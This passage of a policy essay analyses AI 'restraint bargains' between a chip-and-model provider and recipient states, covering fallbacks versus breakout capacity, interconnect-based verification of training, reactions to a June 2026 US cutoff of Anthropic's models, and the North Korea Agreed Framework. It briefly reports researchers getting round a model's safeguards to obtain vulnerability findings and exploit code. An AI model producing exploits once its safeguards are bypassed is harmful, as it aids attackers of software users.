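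Leicht says he is no expert on chips or data centers and that his numbers for them "might be off by a lot", though he feels reasonably confident of the order of magnitude. A true cost of $300 billion or $900 billion would still fit his estimate. He also doesn't expect anyone to carry out the plan, and he offers the essay both as a proposal and as a demonstration of why it would never work.

He thinks the project might deploy a frontier model about two years after launch if things went well. This is in effect an estimate of breakout time for a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia that starts with little compute and no frontier lab. A recipient that already had powered data centers and trained staff would be quicker. A small recipient could not afford the project on its own.

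Leicht also assumes that the coalition can keep buying American chips. He thinks that the United States would be tempted to stop the sales, and that the coalition would protect itself by threatening to withhold things American companies need, including the lithography machines that make advanced chips. Most recipients of a restraint bargain would have nothing comparable to withhold, and if they left the agreement, the provider would have a legal reason to refuse to sell to them.

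Leicht considers anything less ambitious a poor answer to the danger he has in mind, including a "fast-follower" that stays a few months behind the frontier. If the United States withholds the best models and those models determine which countries are powerful, second-best ones won't help. If it doesn't withhold them, other countries can simply import them. This argument would count against a fallback too, but it works only for a government that knows which of these situations it is in, and such a government wouldn't need insurance. There are also cases in between, such as a three-week cutoff, or a hospital that needs adequate AI rather than the best. Leicht himself accepts that fast-followers offer secure access where the frontier doesn't matter, and in *Import Imperatives* he suggested that European allies could keep a developer like Mistral as a joint fallback. His argument is stronger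 against a half-sized breakout program, which could cost tens of billions of dollars and still produce a second-rate model.

### Turning a fallback into a training cluster

Data centers are likely to cause the most suspicion of anything a fallback and breakout capacity share, because a recipient could openly build one to run models and later use it to train them. Developers already use their compute for both. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research, which includes training, after giving research a larger share in 2024.

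A small fallback wouldn't be much use for training. The same analysis that estimates a handful of racks could run a trillion-parameter model assumes 8,000 racks to train one. Epoch AI says that the equivalent of a million H100s (an older Nvidia chip) could handle dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time, so one such run would take a few tens of thousands. A recipient with that many chips could train a model comparable to the leading models of 2023. It would still be far from the frontier, since the largest known data center has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. A recipient that ran most of its economy's AI at home would be a harder case, because it might own hundreds of thousands of chips for innocent reasons.

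The links between the chips matter as well as their number. In conventional large-scale training, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange corrections to its parameters. Chips that run a finished model mostly exchange text with users, which takes far less network capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a way to use this difference. Operators would arrange chips in small groups, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. In its example, a normal link carries 400 gigabits a second and a slow one carries 1 megabit, which is 400,000 times less. Inspectors would have to check the equipment in person at the data center, but they wouldn't need to see the recipient's models or data.

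To convert such a data center, a recipient would first have to replace its links, which would take time and which inspectors might notice. But the method assumes that training needs fast links, as MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* acknowledges. That assumption is weaker for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Much of that work is running the model, as *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out, so hardware for running models can help with training even when the links are slow.

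Inspection is more promising if governments are willing to pay for new equipment. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a serious effort could make it possible within a few years to verify compliance with rules on both the development and the use of AI in data centers. One scheme involves installing hardware built for verification. Until something like that exists, a provider would have to judge a large data center mainly by its size and wiring.

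### Why AI latency needs constant renewal

A training cluster, unlike Japan's plutonium, loses its value quickly as long as frontier training runs keep growing. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, a recipient with enough chips for a frontier training run today will have enough for a fifth of one next year, a twenty-fifth the year after, and less than 1 percent in the third year. It could make up a little of the shortfall by training for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense.

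Better chips offset only part of the cost of keeping up. A dollar buys 49 percent more performance each year, so a cluster five times as powerful as last year's costs about 3.4 times as much. A state that spent $1 billion on chips in the first year would have to spend about $11 billion in the third to stay the same distance from the frontier.

A fallback becomes outdated more slowly. A chip that runs the tax office's model today can run the same model in five years, if it hasn't broken down. By then the same money would buy about seven times the performance, so the old chips would be an expensive way to run anything, but they would still work. A fallback for cyber defense would become outdated faster, because it has to keep up with attackers.

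Skills also fade. Engineers who aren't allowed to train frontier models can read about new methods but can't practice them at full scale, and the best of them may leave for a country where they can. As a partial answer, Ward-Jackson and McBride would keep engineers busy adapting models for businesses and public services, so that their work is useful in normal times. This would maintain a fallback well, but it wouldn't teach anyone to manage a training run on hundreds of thousands of chips.

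The need for renewal also gives a provider some influence that no one has over Japan's plutonium. A recipient that wanted to preserve AI breakout capacity would have to buy huge numbers of new chips every year, mostly from one American company. The provider could count those purchases, and it could let the capacity run down by refusing further sales. (This wouldn't work under a treaty that froze training everywhere, since old chips would then keep most of their value.)

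### Foreign chips and foreign models

Nearly every recipient would have to build its fallback from American chips and, if it wanted the best models, Chinese ones. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) finds chokepoints and near-monopolies at every layer of the technology and concludes that states other than the United States and China can only choose between forms of "managed dependency".

The choice still matters, because some forms of dependence give much more warning than others. If supply were cut off, a recipient with downloaded weights and chips that have no remote switch would see its AI become outdated over several years rather than lose it within hours. Those years might be enough to find another supplier or settle the dispute.

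The rivalry between suppliers also helps, because Washington can't order a Chinese company to stop publishing models and Beijing can't stop the sale of American chips. But an American provider might well insist that recipients avoid Chinese models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, so that condition would put a recipient almost three months further behind.

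Good open-weight models may not keep coming. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht asks why Chinese companies would keep giving away their best work once other countries depended on it, and he notes that American companies find it hard to earn money from models they publish. Späth thinks open models are the main reason second-tier states have access to advanced AI, but he adds "for now", because the leading companies are trying to stop others from copying their models.

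Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, describes a future in which progress is fast, the leading companies block distillation and protect their methods, and the gap between the best models and the open alternatives grows. The United States then has the means and the motive to restrict access. In the earlier insurance calculation, a fallback would recover a smaller share of the loss just as a cutoff became more likely.

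Dependence on chips is harder to end than dependence on models, because chips can't be downloaded. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. A recipient's machines will eventually wear out, and it may be unable to replace them if the provider has persuaded the other suppliers to join its cutoff, as the United States did over South Korea's reprocessing plant.

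## How states have responded to AI cutoffs so far

In June 2026 all users of the most capable American AI models, at home and abroad, lost access overnight. Until then, European talk of a presidential "kill switch" for American technology had been theoretical, as Bergen and Nussbaum wrote that week in *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*. None of the governments that reacted had promised not to build frontier AI, and nobody accused them of breaking any other agreement. Their reactions are therefore evidence about the fear of cutoffs unrelated to any broken agreement, but they reveal very little about how a recipient would respond if a provider enforced a promise of restraint.

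### What happened in June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected members of Project Glasswing, a program in which organizations use Anthropic's models to find weaknesses in their own software.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. The table shows who could use the models over the next few weeks.

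| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The general public | Selected security partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | More than 100 approved US companies and federal agencies |
| July 1 | The general public | Approved US organizations, with foreign partners still waiting |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stated the government's reason in his letter to Anthropic. He wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A report by Amazon researchers prompted the letter. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

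Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to recall a product. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. In the administration's account, reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the company had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously.

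Lutnick restored access in two steps. On June 26 he allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not meet these terms.

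Organizations outside the US remained cut off from Claude Mythos 5 even after the government lifted the export controls that had caused the cutoff. Lutnick announced that exporting Mythos 5 or Fable 5 no longer required a license, in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to US organizations and kept discussing access for the others with the government. Before the order, it had been extending Mythos to organizations in more than 15 countries, including health, power and water providers, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026).

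All the conditions applied to Anthropic, so a foreign government could not regain access to the models by changing its own behavior. The British government lobbied for an exemption over the weekend after the order and heard that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Brazil had been in much the same position in 1974, when American uranium enrichment capacity ran short.

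OpenAI's customers faced a milder restriction that month. On June 26 the company released its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). All were based in the United States, though eNCA's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) adds that their overseas staff could also use the models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited the release at the government's request and doesn't want the practice to become the "long-term default". General release followed on July 9. Other customers waited about two weeks, but nobody lost a service they already had. A recipient would need a fallback much less for a delay than for a cutoff.

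### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a license for a particular export. To apply the letter to Fable 5, the department had to treat an AI model as a controlled item and a foreigner's use of it over the internet as an export.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls both steps novel. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. One of the two provisions cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as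 China and Russia, but the order covered every foreign person.

The Commerce Department could argue that access to a model gives away its technology, because a foreign lab can distill it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Export rules already exempt the release of compiled software to foreigners inside the United States, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct its source code. An American customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later but kept its claim to the power to impose them.

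It had also used the power quickly. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to.

This matters for the insurance calculation because the chance of an undeserved cutoff depends on how freely the provider's officials can stop the supply. A careful foreign lawyer who read the published guidance in May 2026 would probably have put the chance of this kind of cutoff close to zero. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. A White House official cited the order again in July, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". A recipient that relied on American law to protect its access would have been wrong in June and would have had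 little reason to feel safer afterwards.

### Britain: large plans before June, small contracts after

Britain's response is the easiest to track because its government publishes what it spends. When the House of Lords discussed AI and national security on June 16, four days after the cutoff, the minister began by saying that Britain was investing £1.6 billion in its own AI capabilities (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). All of that money predated the cutoff and consisted of a £500 million fund for British AI companies and a £1.1 billion hardware plan published on June 8.

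The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* sets out the hardware plan, which includes £750 million for a national AI supercomputer due in 2030. Of that, £400 million is for chips. The announcement mentions security, but most of it is about jobs, exports and a share of a trillion-dollar chip market.

After June 12, people began to describe the same plan as insurance. University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* called the cutoff "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event" and said the previous week's announcements were ultimately about avoiding that position. The university hosts one of the national AI supercomputers, so it had reason to welcome the argument. Britain's £1.1 billion plan may well work as insurance, but it came before the cutoff. Because both date from June 2026, the plan could easily be mistaken for a response.

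The table separates British commitments from before the cutoff from those that followed.

| Commitment | Amount | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million | Before the cutoff |
| AI Hardware Plan | £1.1 billion | June 8 |
| Addition to the Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million | October 24 |
| Software that lets the armed forces swap AI models | £3.1 million | December 2 |
| Open-weight models on British infrastructure | £2 million | December 2 |

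The October addition is less than 4 percent of what the minister had cited in June. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, explained the addition by saying that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". But in the same announcement, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury also welcomed up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory. The laboratory will therefore start out using models from the two companies whose releases Washington had restricted four months earlier.

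The two December contracts are tiny, but they come closer to providing a fallback than anything in the hardware plan. One pays a British company, Doubleword, to give government departments access to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure for 18 months. The other, with the defense company Arondite, is meant to let the armed forces change suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. Both belong to a £180 million procurement scheme described in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Its other aims include giving start-ups their first government customer and halving the cost of running models.

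Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, made a more ambitious proposal in the June debate. He wanted the institute to lead the training of a national model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". That wouldn't buy a frontier model at the prices given earlier, though it might pay for a modest fallback. Ministers did not take up the idea, though the minister offered to write to him about it. She preferred to invest in products that other countries can't do without, which amounts to a bet on mutual dependence. In November, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) announced a state investment in one candidate, the chip designer Fractile, but it will take years to find out whether anyone depends on it.

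Outside government, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) reported that the limits on the Anthropic and OpenAI models had alarmed Europeans, and that the White House had apparently imposed them at its sole discretion. Some experts doubted the danger, including the trade economist Matthias Bauer, whom Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* quotes as "highly sceptical" that the Trump administration would switch off digital services in Britain or Europe. The same article also reports that American sanctions in 2025 had blocked the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court from his Microsoft email. That cutoff was political, though it affected only one person's email account, and Bauer may be right that cutting off a whole country is a different matter.

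### France, the European Union and Canada

The French government cited the cutoff as its reason for acting. On June 16, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the civil service would get a tool based on models from the French company Mistral, and that the domestic intelligence agency would replace the American software company Palantir with a French supplier. "France must have its own tools," he said, mentioning the Anthropic models.

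Four days is very little time to choose a supplier for a national civil service, so Lecornu was probably using the cutoff to defend decisions already well advanced. The replacement of Palantir was also less immediate than it sounded. Palantir said it had renewed its contract with the agency for several years in late 2025 and that the contract was still fully in effect.

President Macron was meanwhile trying to get the American models back. At the G7 summit in Evian that week, he led talks on supplying the most advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). He had also discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The summit was the first G7 summit where the heads of AI companies joined a working session, according to the G7 Research Group. France therefore responded to the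 cutoff by promoting a domestic supplier and by asking for more access to a foreign one. These responses are compatible, because a government that expects to keep using a service has more reason both to insure against losing it and to negotiate about it.

The European Union's institutions hedged less in public and negotiated more. Some members of the European Parliament called the American power to cut off access a kill switch and demanded technological sovereignty, but the European Commission was still seeking access to Mythos in early July. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Commission was using another American model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in the meantime. The Commission also had a delegation in the United States arranging talks on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity, though its spokesman said European law was "not up for negotiation".

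In the last week of June, with Fable 5 still switched off, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led group launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of critical minerals, chips and other things that AI depends on. Their decision to join then suggests that the cutoff had not persuaded European leaders to get away from American technology as fast as they could.

But joining doesn't prove that they trusted Washington. Europe cannot make enough advanced chips for itself, so even a government that wanted a domestic fallback would need good relations with its suppliers. Membership might also give Europe some influence over a supply chain that includes ASML. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian AI developer Cohere, told Axios that governments had decided to join Pax Silica and work with American companies where they could, and "build around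 what we can't". Bhadelia has a commercial interest in this account because Cohere sells an alternative to American models, but it fits what France did.

Within two days of the cutoff, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that "nobody's done anything wrong in this situation", but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg Law's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). This is close to the standard argument for why a state with a clean record should hedge. Earlier in the year, before the cutoff, he had made his main proposal, a coalition of middle powers that would share computing resources and use their companies' place in the supply chain as bargaining leverage. Canada's C$2 billion program for domestic AI compute dates from 2024.

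Some private customers also reacted. Cohere's chief AI officer reported a "huge" number of inquiries in the days after the order, though inquiries don't commit anyone to buy and the company had an incentive to publicize them. The cutoff did not prompt Mistral's talks with investors about nearly doubling its valuation, which Bloomberg had reported before the order went out.

### India, Japan and South Korea

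Asian governments were paying for domestic AI well before June 2026. In March 2024, India approved a national AI program of roughly $1.2 billion that subsidizes chips for local developers, and a year later it picked the start-up Sarvam to build a national model. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to develop domestic foundation models. Japan has been subsidizing Rapidus, a company that hopes to make advanced chips, since 2022. These programs cannot be responses to the loss of Fable 5, so they are evidence of hedging only if governments already feared such a loss.

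A "sovereign" program can still depend on the United States. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea's government and companies with more than 260,000 of its chips. The chips protect South Korea against the loss of an online model, but not against the end of chip sales. Japan and South Korea were also among the first members of Pax Silica, and India joined in February 2026. Indian companies are also large customers for American models. Under a partnership with Anthropic, Tata Consultancy Services will provide the company's model Claude to 50,000 employees.

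Some governments wanted a say in American decisions more than they wanted a substitute for American models. An official from the United Arab Emirates told Axios that strategic partners should be "included in the process", so that they would apply similar standards to the technology instead of having controls imposed on them. A state with a say in these decisions would need a fallback less, as long as Washington kept listening to it during a security scare.

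### China and the chips it was afraid to buy

China has faced a much longer cutoff, from chips rather than models. Its response shows how a large state acts when it expects foreign supply to stay unreliable for years. It is a poor guide to what a state that accepts restraint would do, because China is the provider's main rival and never accepted restraint in exchange for supply.

American policy on chip exports has been both strict and erratic. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within them. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license for the H20 too, but in July it said it would grant the licenses.

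On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained "backdoors" that would let someone track it or shut it down remotely. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, which a bill introduced that May would have required. Nvidia answered that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and argued publicly against adding any. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and its chief financial officer said large orders had not come because of geopolitics and growing competition in China.

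It is hard to say how much of this was real fear of a remote switch. The Chinese government also wanted customers for domestic chipmakers such as Huawei, and a security warning could help them win some. Lutnick had said on television that July that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to its technology, which reportedly annoyed officials in Beijing. Any of these motives would have been enough to reduce demand a little.

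Even so, the episode raises a problem for Belfield's proposal to build a renewable certificate into exported chips, because the easier chips are to revoke, the more reason a recipient has to keep a fallback that doesn't use them. Chinese officials turned buyers away from a chip over a switch that its maker said did not exist. A recipient that knew the switch was there would probably keep some other chips in reserve, and it might refuse to run its hospitals on the ones with the switch.

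Estimates of how far China has replaced foreign chips vary widely. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some outside estimates were several times higher, partly because they included chips that Huawei assembled from silicon the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made earlier. Chip counts are also weak evidence of the chips' quality, or of whether developers use them for training or only to run finished models.

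Market shares are easier to find but can mislead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50, and he called the controls a failure. In a hypothetical example, a country buys 95 foreign chips and 5 domestic ones each year. The supplier then limits it to 20 foreign chips, and domestic output grows to 20. The domestic share rises from 5 to 50 percent, but the country gets 40 chips instead of 100. One would expect the domestic share to rise if the controls were provoking substitution, but also if they were simply working as intended and limiting the country's chip supply.

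China's effort to make its own chips began before the US export controls. It set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014 and announced its Made in China 2025 industrial plan the following year. The later controls probably both helped and hindered this effort. They gave Huawei a protected market by keeping out Nvidia's best products, but parallel limits on chipmaking equipment made it harder for Huawei to supply that market. Critics of the policy tend to emphasize the first effect and its defenders the second. The argument is unlikely to end soon, because nobody can observe what China would have done with free access to American chips after 2022.

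Few recipient states could copy China, which has an enormous home market, an existing chip industry and a government prepared to absorb losses for a decade. A smaller state that lost access to chips would have to find another seller.

### How much half a year can reveal

Some kinds of hedging take much longer than six months. If the cutoff persuaded a government to build a large data center, the only visible sign so far might be a planning application. By contrast, an official can download an open-weight model in an afternoon without telling anyone. The responses visible by December 2026 are mostly speeches, software contracts and additions to existing funds, and these may not be the ones that matter most.

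There is also no good baseline for measuring the cutoff's effect. Chavez's count of government-backed sovereign AI projects had already more than tripled in the two years before the cutoff, so many new ones would have appeared in the second half of 2026 whatever Washington did. To show that the cutoff caused hedging, researchers would need to find spending above that trend, or a decision that officials changed after June 12. The French announcement and the two British contracts are candidates, but each could also be explained by an industrial policy that was already heading the same way.

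The cutoff was also mild. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so hardly anyone had time to build essential services around it, and Anthropic kept its older models running, so most customers fell back only one generation. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a return to the status quo. Losing Mythos was more serious for the organizations that had been using it to defend their networks, and Chatham House, in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), expected many allies to applaud its return. A government that decided after this cutoff that it could manage without a large reserve may have judged the event correctly, but we couldn't infer from its restraint what it would do after losing every American model for a year.

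The responses are at least consistent with the earlier estimate that most states can afford a fallback but not breakout capacity. Britain and France paid for ways to run or replace existing models, and the British minister did not take an opportunity to commit to a national model. But both countries were free to build whatever they liked. A restraint bargain would forbid the frontier project that Britain declined to fund, and governments sometimes value an option more when they have to give it up.

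Next year's budgets will be a better test of governments' commitment than June's speeches, because backup plans are easy to announce soon after a cutoff. If governments are still paying to keep a second supplier ready in 2028, while American models are working normally and finance ministries are looking for savings, that will be much stronger evidence that they regard the risk as permanent.

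## How a fallback can weaken the restraint

Britain and France have made no promise of restraint, so their new fallbacks can't undermine one. In a restraint bargain, however, the provider enforces the promise mainly by threatening a cutoff, and a fallback is meant to make a cutoff hurt less. It works equally well whether the recipient cheated or the provider cut it off by mistake.

### A smaller penalty for cheating

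Suppose the recipient in the earlier insurance example is considering a secret training program that would be worth 60 to it. The provider has an 80 percent chance of detecting the program and would respond with a year's cutoff. As before, a year without access costs the recipient 100, and its fallback recovers 40 percent of that. If the recipient cares only about average gains and losses, it keeps its promise when

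B < d × (1 − r) × L

where B is the value of the breach, d is the chance of detection, and r and L mean the same as before. Without a fallback, cheating has an expected cost of 0.8 × 100 = 80, which is more than the breach is worth. With a fallback, the expected cost is 0.8 × 60 = 48, so cheating pays.

Better inspections wouldn't solve this. Even if the provider were certain to catch the recipient, the recipient would lose 60 by cheating, exactly as much as it would gain. The provider could instead offer a more valuable service, but L would have to rise above 125, and a recipient with more to lose from a cutoff also has more reason to insure against one.

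A breach worth 30 wouldn't be worthwhile even with a fallback, and one worth 100 would be worthwhile even without one, so the fallback changes the decision only for breaches worth between 48 and 80. Nobody knows how many governments would be in that range. The provider may also have penalties that an AI fallback can't soften. If it added trade sanctions that increased the recipient's losses by 40, the expected loss from cheating with a fallback would return to 80. A fallback therefore weakens a bargain most when losing access to AI is the only punishment.

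Breakout capacity also reduces the penalty by making it shorter. A recipient that could train its own frontier model within six months of a cutoff would go without one for only half a year, so it would lose about 50 instead of 100, even with no fallback.

### Less time to respond

A provider needs time to detect a breach, agree on a response and put enough pressure on the recipient to change its mind. Suppose these steps take four, two and twelve months, for a total of eighteen. If the recipient's breakout time is two years, the pressure works six months before the recipient has a frontier model. If the breakout time is one year, the recipient has its model six months before the pressure works.

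The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann describes the nuclear version of this problem in the book chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*. Eighteen countries have tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, but only seven succeeded, and they took an average of 15 years to build a large plant. A country with such a plant has finished the slowest part of making a bomb, so other governments have fewer chances to stop it with sanctions, offers of aid or air strikes.

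A small AI fallback gives a much smaller head start than that, because it includes little of the hardware that frontier training needs. It might save a few months of hiring. A country that ran most of its economy's AI at home would be much closer to breakout.

Breakout time depends mostly on how much hardware the recipient has, while the penalty for cheating depends on how well the fallback replaces the lost service. A provider could reasonably decide that a small but very good fallback would leave it enough time to respond, even though that fallback would make the recipient less afraid of a cutoff.

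A country can also have a short breakout time without hedging. Fuhrmann thinks a highly industrialized state with no enrichment or reprocessing plant might be able to build a bomb in less than a year if it made doing so its top priority.

Nuclear experts roughly agree on what to measure. The Singapore research school RSIS (2026) describes breakout time as the time a country would need to produce 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 percent enrichment, given its declared stockpile and its plants. AI has no comparable standard measure, and one would be hard to define while the most advanced systems keep improving.

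### When insurance looks like preparation

The provider also has to judge what a recipient's new data center is for. Suppose it has bargains with 100 recipients and believes, correctly, that 10 of them secretly plan to resume frontier work. Nine of those 10 build a large data center, and so do 27 of the 90 honest recipients, who only want insurance. Of the 36 recipients that build one, 9 plan to cheat, so the chance that a recipient with a new data center plans to cheat is 25 percent, compared with 10 percent for all recipients.

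If the provider cuts off every state that builds, three-quarters of the states it punishes will be innocent. The remaining honest recipients will notice, and more of them will want insurance. Some may hide it, which will make them look even more like cheats when the provider finds out. In this spiral of suspicion, the provider's response to a hedge confirms the fear that led the recipient to hedge.

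The spiral isn't inevitable. If 54 of the honest recipients built data centers instead of 27, a new one would be weaker evidence of bad intentions, because the chance that its owner planned to cheat would be only 14 percent. That should reassure a provider that cared mainly about intentions a little, but one that cared mainly about capability would probably become more alarmed, because there would be 63 large data centers instead of 36.

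Whitlark and Mehta note in *Hedging Our Bets* (2019) that in a tense region, even a government with no interest in weapons may struggle to convince others that its nuclear program is benign. They worry about arms races and misperception as more states acquire nuclear latency.

Some evidence suggests that openness helps. *Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark, 2022) found that the United States made more cooperative overtures to states that had laboratory-scale enrichment or reprocessing plants and did not hide them. Washington may have been trying to win these states over before they went further. The result is a correlation and concerns small plants, but it counts against the idea that any visible hedge will lead a provider to withdraw.

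### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program in return for energy. It would stop running a small reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, and stop building two larger reactors. A US-led consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), would build two modern power reactors less suited to making bomb material, and would supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until they were ready.

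Both sides kept the means to back out of the deal. The United States could stop the oil shipments or the reactor construction. North Korea didn't have to dismantle its frozen plants until shortly before the second new reactor was complete. It could also keep its spent fuel, which held enough plutonium for several weapons, until the nuclear components for the first reactor began to arrive. In 1998 the US defense secretary, William Cohen, warned that North Korea could be producing plutonium again within weeks.

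Cohen was trying to persuade Congress to pay for the oil. Cirincione and Wolfsthal (1998), in *Breach of Contract in Korea*, reported that legislators were resisting a request for $35 million. The House bill provided nothing, and the Senate approved the money only if the president certified, among other things, that North Korea wasn't supplying missile technology to states that sponsored terrorism. The 1994 agreement did not cover missiles, so the provider's legislature was adding conditions to a bargain already in force.

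The reactors were even further behind. The target date was 2003, but in June 2002 the Congressional Research Service (2002), which advises the US Congress, reported that most estimates put completion well beyond 2010. KEDO poured the concrete for the first reactor that August.

Meanwhile, North Korea had been working on uranium enrichment, a route to the bomb that didn't require the frozen plants. According to *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework* (Pollack, 2003), US intelligence concluded this in the summer of 2002 and thought the program had probably begun in the late 1990s. In October an American envoy confronted officials in Pyongyang, and one reportedly admitted to the program.

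The agreement then collapsed within three months. On November 14 KEDO announced that it would stop the oil from December (Kerr 2002, *KEDO Suspends Oil Shipments to North Korea*). On December 12 North Korea said it would restart the frozen plants. It expelled the inspectors at the end of the month, and on January 10, 2003, it said it was leaving the NPT.

Each government accused the other of defaulting first. The table lists their main complaints, drawn mostly from the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

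| Complaint | Evidence for it | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| United States: North Korea was secretly enriching uranium | North Korea had promised to take steps toward a 1992 declaration that ruled out enrichment plants | The freeze itself covered only the plutonium program |
| United States: North Korea hadn't accounted for its earlier plutonium | The CIA thought that one or two weapons' worth was missing | Full inspections weren't due until much of the reactor project was complete |
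| North Korea: the reactors were years late | KEDO poured the first concrete only in August 2002 | North Korea's own 1998 missile test caused some of the delay |
| North Korea: the United States was still hostile | President Bush had called it part of an "axis of evil" | American officials had said several times that they had no intention of attacking |

Nobody outside North Korea knows why it started enriching uranium. It may have meant to cheat all along, or it may have wanted insurance against a provider that kept threatening not to pay. A program that began in the late 1990s fits both explanations.

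Pollack concludes that by 2002 neither government saw a compelling reason to keep the agreement, and that the intelligence allowed both to treat their obligations as void. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later wrote that the intelligence was "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework". A recipient's hedge can therefore greatly help officials on the provider's side who already want to end the bargain.

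The cutoff was also a poor response to the danger that prompted it. In November 2002 the CIA thought the enrichment plant was at least three years from operating. By stopping the oil, the United States and its partners lost the freeze on plutonium plants that North Korea could restart almost at once. (This may not have been a miscalculation. The Congressional Research Service (2003) listed ending the agreement as a main element of the Bush administration's policy.)

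Still, the freeze had lasted eight years even though North Korea could have ended it at any time. The American diplomat Thomas Hubbard estimated in 2003 that without the agreement North Korea might have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons. For most of that period, North Korea kept the means to build weapons and still exercised restraint. The agreement broke down over a hidden program rather than the frozen plants, which everyone knew about.

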